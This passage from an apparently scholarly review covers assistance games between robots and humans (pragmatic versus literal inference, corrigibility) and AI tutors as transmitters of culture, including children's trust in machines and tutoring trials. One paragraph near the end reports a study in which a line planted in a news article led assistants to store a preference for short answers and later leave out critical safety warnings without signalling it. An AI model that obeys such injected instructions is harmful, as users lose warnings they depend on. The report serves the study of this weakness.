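Such a robot is a *literal robot*. It interprets behaviour as coming from a *literal human*, who simply pursues the goal. A *pragmatic robot* interprets behaviour as coming from a *pedagogic human*, who chooses actions partly to inform the robot.

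Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out how a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic human would play an assistance game. Earlier work had shown how to compute the best pair of strategies, but only for a perfectly rational human who could agree on a strategy with the robot beforehand. Their model drops both assumptions. It has three connected parts:

- **The value function.** Q is the total reward the pair can expect if the human and robot take particular actions now, given the state of the world, the robot's current belief and what the human wants. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, including the effects of any change in the robot's belief.
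- **The human.** She is noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). The rationality coefficient β says how reliably she picks the better action: at 0 she acts at random, and as it grows towards infinity she always picks the best.
- **The robot.** It applies Bayes' rule to her choice, as the learner does in pedagogical sampling, and then takes the action with the highest expected Q.

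The human has to know what the robot will conclude from an action before she can judge how good the action is. The robot's conclusion depends on how likely she would be to take that action under each goal, which depends on how good the action would be under each goal. A solution is a fixed point, where her choices and the robot's interpretation of them agree. Fisac and colleagues find it by working backwards from the end of the game, where there is no future left to influence.

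They took the idea of a fixed point between teacher and learner from Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, but changed the teacher's goal. In pedagogical sampling, the teacher wants the learner to believe the right thing, whereas here she wants the task done and teaches only because a robot that understands the task is more useful.

The pragmatic robot assumes that the human always takes its learning into account. The model contains nothing like an ostensive signal, and it does not build directly on Csibra and Gergely's theory.

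### Cooking without speaking

Fisac and colleagues tested the model in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen where a human and a robot prepare a meal together. Only the human knows the recipe, and she can't or won't say what it is. In one example she wants tomato soup, but the robot starts out expecting salad, which needs spinach. She waits when she could have chopped spinach. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe. She might therefore be leaving the spinach to the robot, so it never works out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used this chance to make that clear. It switches to soup, and they finish the meal.

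Each simulated robot began with no idea which of four recipes the human wanted. At β = 5, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic human cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal robot and literal human. At β = 1, when the human's actions were much more random, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. A literal robot with a perfectly rational literal human still succeeded only 71 per cent of the time. Each robot worked with exactly the kind of human it expected, so these figures don't show what happens when a robot is wrong about the human.

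Solving such games is slow because the standard method considers every possible rule for matching the human's actions to her goals. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead worked out her best action directly from the robot's plan. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. In one of their solutions, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. She starts on the tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Both recipes need bread, so the robot learns more from her waiting than it would if she prepared some.

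Waiting works as a signal only if both players understand it the same way. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. The human could press red for red and blue for blue, or the reverse. Either convention is a fixed point, since neither player gains by abandoning it alone. People tend to settle on the obvious one, but the equations contain no reason to prefer it.

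Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied whether the human and the robot could develop a good convention by playing repeatedly. They proved that the pair's long-run average reward can be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. The result also requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which real people may not do.

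### When the person isn't teaching

A more basic misunderstanding occurs when the robot treats someone as a teacher and she isn't one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example in which a robot watches someone walk to her destination and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The paths over the grass and along the pavement are equally good. If grass is allowed, a literal human picks either path at random, but a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she isn't teaching, becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is, becomes certain, and it may well be wrong if she was merely walking to her destination.

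Milli and Dragan proved that this kind of mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Let U(human, robot) be the payoff that the two share. In any game with a shared payoff:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so the literal robot cannot do better with her.
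2. The pedagogic human adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so the pragmatic robot cannot do better with her.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. But the best pair includes a pragmatic robot, so this result alone does not mean that robots should be literal. A pragmatic robot could still be the better choice if most people are pedagogic.

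Milli and Dragan then compared the two robots using the paths people had taken across coloured tiles in Ho and colleagues' experiment. Each robot had to guess which of the three colours were safe. As the proof implies, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were showing the task, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot should have had the advantage there, and it did win with simulated teachers, who followed the model of teaching. The problem was therefore that real people taught differently from the model.

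Some of the people showing the task may hardly have been teaching. The literal model fit 90 per cent of the people doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of those showing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70 per cent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways.

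A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' moves much better than either model alone, but a robot that used it was no better at guessing the safe colours. Milli and Dragan show why better predictions need not lead to better guesses. If people do something that makes sense under only one goal, the robot can identify the goal even if its model is badly wrong about how often they do it. The accuracy of its guesses therefore depends on how well the model handles behaviour that fits several goals, and a model can predict better overall while handling such behaviour worse.

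The experiment involved only 60 participants and one kind of task, and the demonstrators believed they were teaching another person. People might take more care, or less, when teaching a robot.

### When the robot can't be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, respond that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, and only the human knows which. One block already stands on top of another. The human adds one block, and then the robot adds one. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns a point and each misplaced one loses a point, so a finished shape is worth 2 points.

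A literal human who wants the first shape always places her block at the side. If she wants the second, she can start with either position and picks one at random. Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants the first shape. When a literal robot sees her place a block at the side, its belief rises to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

This value is the maximum, because it already assumes that she never makes a mistake. If b is below 1/3, the maximum is below 1/2, and the robot builds the second shape. It places its block on top if hers is at the side and at the side if hers is on top, so she can't get the first shape whatever she does.

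One round of mutual reasoning lets the pair exceed this limit. The pedagogic human imagines a literal robot that occasionally makes a mistake. If she wants the first shape, she can succeed only if the robot mistakenly places its block at the side, which completes the shape if hers is there too. If she wants the second, a mistake would spoil it. The robot is less likely to make one if she places her block on top, because it then knows for certain which shape she wants. So she places her block at the side for the first shape and on top for the second. A pragmatic robot expects this, so after a single move it knows which shape she wants.

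This depends on the human noticing a difference that may be small. With b = 0.2 and an imagined robot whose own β is 1, someone who wants the second shape expects to gain 0.44 points by placing her block on top instead of at the side. If the imagined robot is more reliable, with a β of 5, she expects to gain only 0.07. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume a perfectly rational human, who acts on any advantage, but a real person might not notice such a small one.

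They prove that one round is enough in *action-separable* games, where the pedagogic human's best actions for one goal are never among her best actions for another, and signalling her goal doesn't reduce her immediate reward. In other games one round may or may not be enough. It is enough in the paperclip game, which is not action-separable because it has infinitely many values of θ but only three actions. Teaching in that game sometimes reduces her immediate reward by 0.02.

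Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The block game shows what this control is worth. With b = 0.2, the average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal human** | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Pedagogic human** | 1.6 | 2.0 |

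The literal robot always builds the second shape, which is what the human wants 80 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 with either human. The pragmatic robot always places its block at the side, so the shape depends on where the human places hers. A pedagogic human always gets the shape she wants. A literal human gets it whenever she wants the first shape, but only half the time when she wants the second, because she doesn't know that her choice of position matters. The average with a literal human is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

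Both papers are therefore right about their own case. The pragmatic robot gives people control, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say, but this helps only people who know they have it. For everyone else, the literal robot is safer, as Milli and Dragan say. In this game, the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of people teach. If b is above 1/3, the choice of robot makes no difference, because both robots always place their block at the side.

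A robot that could tell how a person was trying to help it would not have to assume this in advance. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues had people give advice about picking mushrooms. A pragmatic listener that also estimated how far ahead the speaker was planning earned more from this advice than a literal listener (0.94 compared with 0.79). In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft building game with over 10^400 possible goals, using a model of the human based partly on recordings of real players. People rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

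## AI tutors as transmitters of culture

An AI tutor reverses the roles in an assistance game. The system has the knowledge, and the person has to work out what its answers mean. How much she should infer from those answers depends on whether they were chosen to teach her.

### Learning from robots and voice assistants

Infants will follow a robot's gaze, but they learn little from that alone. In *The power of human gaze on infant learning*, Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues (2013) showed 12-month-olds videos of a person or a robot looking at an object. The infants followed both gazes, but they processed the object better only when a person had looked at it. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a review of research on gaze and language, describes a related experiment in which 12-month-olds expected to find an object where a person was looking, but not where a robot was. Ten-month-olds did not expect one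 in either case.

Twelve-month-olds paid more attention to an object when a robot spoke to them as well as looking at the object. The more the robot addressed the infants and referred to the object in its speech, the better they processed the object. Non-speech sounds had no such effect, so the infants were probably not just reacting to noise, though a voice may hold their attention in ways that other sounds don't. The result fits the theory of natural pedagogy, under which infants should learn from whoever gives them ostensive signals.

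Watching other people interact with a robot may also help. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, some 18-month-olds watched an adult play an imitation game with a robot, and others saw the robot stand still. Scientific American reported that 13 of the 16 who had watched the game later followed the robot's gaze to a toy, compared with 3 of the 16 who had seen it stand still.

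Preschoolers can learn some things about as well from a robot as from a person. Araguas, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children*, randomly assigned 62 children aged three to six to a human or a robot demonstrator. The two groups did about equally well on most tasks, though a study of this size could miss a modest difference. Children become more willing to judge a robot by its accuracy as they get older. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (2026), Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann found that three-year-olds hesitated to side with an accurate robot against an inaccurate person, while five-year-olds sided with whichever was accurate.

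Children may trust voice assistants too much. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 143 children aged four to six whether they would put science questions to a voice assistant or to another child. Another 167 chose between the assistant and a teacher. An experimenter then read out an answer from each source. One answer gave a reason, such as that fish take in water through their gills, and the other was circular, such as that fish breathe under the water. In both experiments, most children preferred the assistant both before and after hearing the answers. They also tended to rate the assistant's explanations as good even when they were circular, but did not do so for the teacher's.

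The quality of the explanations had some effect on the children's choices. Across the five questions, children were more likely to side with the assistant against the teacher when the assistant had the better explanations. When the teacher had the better ones, children were evenly split over who was better at answering science questions. The comparison favoured the assistant, because each child heard about the device she knew best, whereas the teacher was only a picture. The experimenter asked which answer the children liked, so the experiments measured preference, not learning.

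A learner can also think a machine is knowledgeable without thinking it is helpful, and pedagogical sampling requires both. In *The Minds That Matter*, children rated a robot with a "mind" as intelligent and wanted to learn from it, but the robot they rated as benevolent was one with a "heart". *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) notes that children often overestimate how much conversational agents know. In one of the earlier studies it reviews, children's trust changed most when they learned where an agent got its information.

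### Teacher or library?

A language model gets most of its information from text that people wrote for other readers. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, therefore compared such models to writing, print and libraries. These cultural technologies pass on what people have discovered but do not produce new discoveries. The psychologists tested this by asking children, adults and models to solve problems with unusual tools. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time, not far above the roughly 76 per cent for GPT-4, the best of the models.

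In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number that a stranger can use, and a language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of writing. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues accepted that artificial systems might one day discover truths as people do, but thought that the systems of 2025 were very far from doing so and that making language models larger would not give them this ability.

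*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that machines have a more active role in cultural evolution. Culture evolves when people produce new ideas, pass them on and keep some of them, and machines now take part in all three processes. Recommendation algorithms influence which ideas people see, people learn from chatbots, and game-playing programs have found strategies that human players then studied.

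The 2023 claim that language models imitate but do not innovate no longer holds. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify, so the proof's correctness does not depend on its resemblance to earlier human work.

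The rest of the cultural-technology view does not depend on that claim. *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, still argues that it is a mistake to expect large models to become agents with their own motives. A system could prove a theorem without having motives, so the proofs don't settle whether large models will develop them. They also don't show that a system can teach, since a good mathematician may misjudge what a beginner needs to hear.

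The comparison with older technologies also suggests that an AI tutor might teach exceptions badly. Farrell and colleagues point out that language models tend to be less accurate about rare or new situations than about those common in their training data. If millions of people used a tutor with this weakness, they might all miss the same exceptions.

Scientists often state their findings as general truths, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and so do language models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements differently. A learner who expects a lesson to hold for a whole kind of thing may therefore apply the statement to cases the researchers did not have in mind.

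### Hints and answers

Trials of AI tutoring show that learning depends heavily on the kind of help the system gives. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. After a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised with only their notes and textbook, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but withheld the answer. All of them then took an exam without AI.

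During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI. Many students in the chatbot group had simply asked it for solutions. The tutor group did about as well as the group without AI, so the tutor's hints prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain on the exam.

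Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had better results with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student studied one topic in a class built around group activities and another at home with a tutor based on GPT-4. The median test score before the lessons was 2.75. It rose to 3.5 after the class and to 4.5 after the AI lesson. Students spent a median of 49 minutes on the AI lesson, compared with 60 in class. They took the test straight after each lesson, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered later.

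These trials differ in the students' age, the subject and what the AI tutor was compared with, so their results do not contradict each other. In both, people planned much of the teaching in advance. The Turkish tutor's instructions included the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and the Harvard tutor worked from prepared step-by-step solutions. A good result therefore reflects the lesson designers' work as much as the model's ability to choose what a student needs.

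*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, November 2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers that found only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

### Choosing what to show

In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 language models choose what to teach when nobody has planned the lesson. The models played the teacher in a game that psychologists had used to study human teachers. A learner moves down a network of circles, collecting the points in each one, but knows only some of the links between them. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may reveal one link.

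An ideal teacher works backwards from the route to what the learner probably knows. Let K be a set of links that she might know and V(K) the most points she could earn with them. The value of revealing link x is then

U(x) = Σ P(K, given her route) × [V(K with x added) − V(K)]

where the sum runs over every possible K. In one of the examples, the learner passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. A link also runs from the second of these to a circle worth 3. She would have taken that link if she had known about it, so she evidently does not. Revealing it raises her total to 2 + 1 + 3 = 6.

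A teacher could save effort by ignoring the learner and revealing whichever link joins the circles with the most points. This strategy picks the same link in the example but does much worse in other networks. People were divided between the two strategies, whereas most of the language models taught most like the ideal teacher. Seven models taught poorly on largely the same networks that people found difficult (r = .76 to .89).

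A second experiment makes it less clear that the models reason about the learner. Before teaching, some models had to list three links that the learner probably didn't know, an exercise that had improved people's teaching. The models made sensible lists, but they did not reliably teach better afterwards, and some taught worse. Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could have learned to map routes directly to good advice without representing what the learner knows. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

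Real students also reveal less about themselves than a route through a network does. Developers train tutors to adapt to students, but mostly use other language models to play the student. *Sherpa* (2026) rewards a model according to how much its simulated students improve. *AdaTutor* (2026) uses simulated students to compare teaching strategies, and cautions that its results do not demonstrate human learning. That caution is warranted because, according to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), simulated students tend to drop a misconception at any hint of correction and then work out the answer from what the underlying model already knows. A tutor could succeed with such students without finding out what they had misunderstood. *Sherpa* tries to avoid this by building its students on a less capable model, so that the model does not have to simulate knowing less than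 it does.

### What a learner may infer from silence

The simulated learner in the network game replans her route with the new link and concludes nothing from the links the teacher left out. Human learners do draw such conclusions, like the preschoolers who stopped looking for a toy's other functions after a lesson on one. The model of pedagogical sampling suggests that a learner who wrongly assumes an AI system selected its answer for her will make the same mistake and take whatever is missing as unimportant or untrue. Experiments with AI systems have tested related behaviour, but not this prediction.

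An AI tutor may omit information for reasons unrelated to the learner's needs. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied assistants that store a user's preferences and apply them to later conversations. In one test, an assistant summarised a news article containing a line that instructed AI systems to save a preference for short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved it every time, as if the user had asked for it. Gemini's later answers then left out a critical item in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent after the same article without the line. For DeepSeek, the figures were 84 and 7 per cent. Nearly all the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Other models were less susceptible, and Claude Haiku never stored the preference. Brevity alone does not explain the omissions, since Gemini could fit a safety warning about a generator into a 23-word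 answer.

A rough calculation shows how this could mislead someone. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that using a device in a certain way is dangerous or safe, and that an answer never warns of a danger that doesn't exist. If the answer omits a real danger with probability m, then after reading an answer with no warning she should believe that there is a danger with probability

(m × 1/2) / (m × 1/2 + 1/2) = m / (1 + m)

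If we use Gemini's figures as the chance, m, of omitting this particular warning, m is normally 0.21 and her belief should fall from 50 to about 17 per cent. With the planted preference, m is 0.93 and her belief should fall only to 48 per cent. But she doesn't know about the planted preference, so she will still lower her belief to 17 per cent.

Adults may be less inclined than children to interpret an AI system's choices in this way. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) found in *Capable but not cooperative?* that people read less into an ambiguous message when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than a person, even though they rated ChatGPT as highly capable. If the same is true of omissions, adults would have some protection.

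Yet people will work out what a machine has left unsaid when they know enough. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people monitor four simulated drones with a voice assistant. For half of them, the assistant shortened its alerts when an earlier briefing should have made the rest clear, saying "battery low" without naming the drone. After such alerts, people's first click was right 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 29.0 per cent expected from the message alone. They also caught more problems overall than people whose assistant spelled everything out (85.8 per cent against 78.5), partly because short alerts left time for other alerts. This worked because the assistant had an accurate model of what they had been told. The study did not test whether they took silence about a drone as a sign that it was safe.

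People who lack that knowledge may invent something to fill the gap. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of AI systems and found that participants often made up missing information without noticing. The researchers propose a conversational guide that detects when someone wants information an explanation lacks and supplies it.

A tutor could also make clear that its lesson is incomplete. Sebree (2026), in *Flexible Minds in Context*, showed 220 children aged three to seven a light that came on either when an adult pressed a button or, more surprisingly, when she waved a finger. After the surprising demonstration, children tried a wider range of actions if the adult had said "I wonder how this toy works" than if she had said "This is how my toy works". The teachers in that experiment were human, and it is an open question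 whether the same words from an AI tutor would keep a learner exploring.
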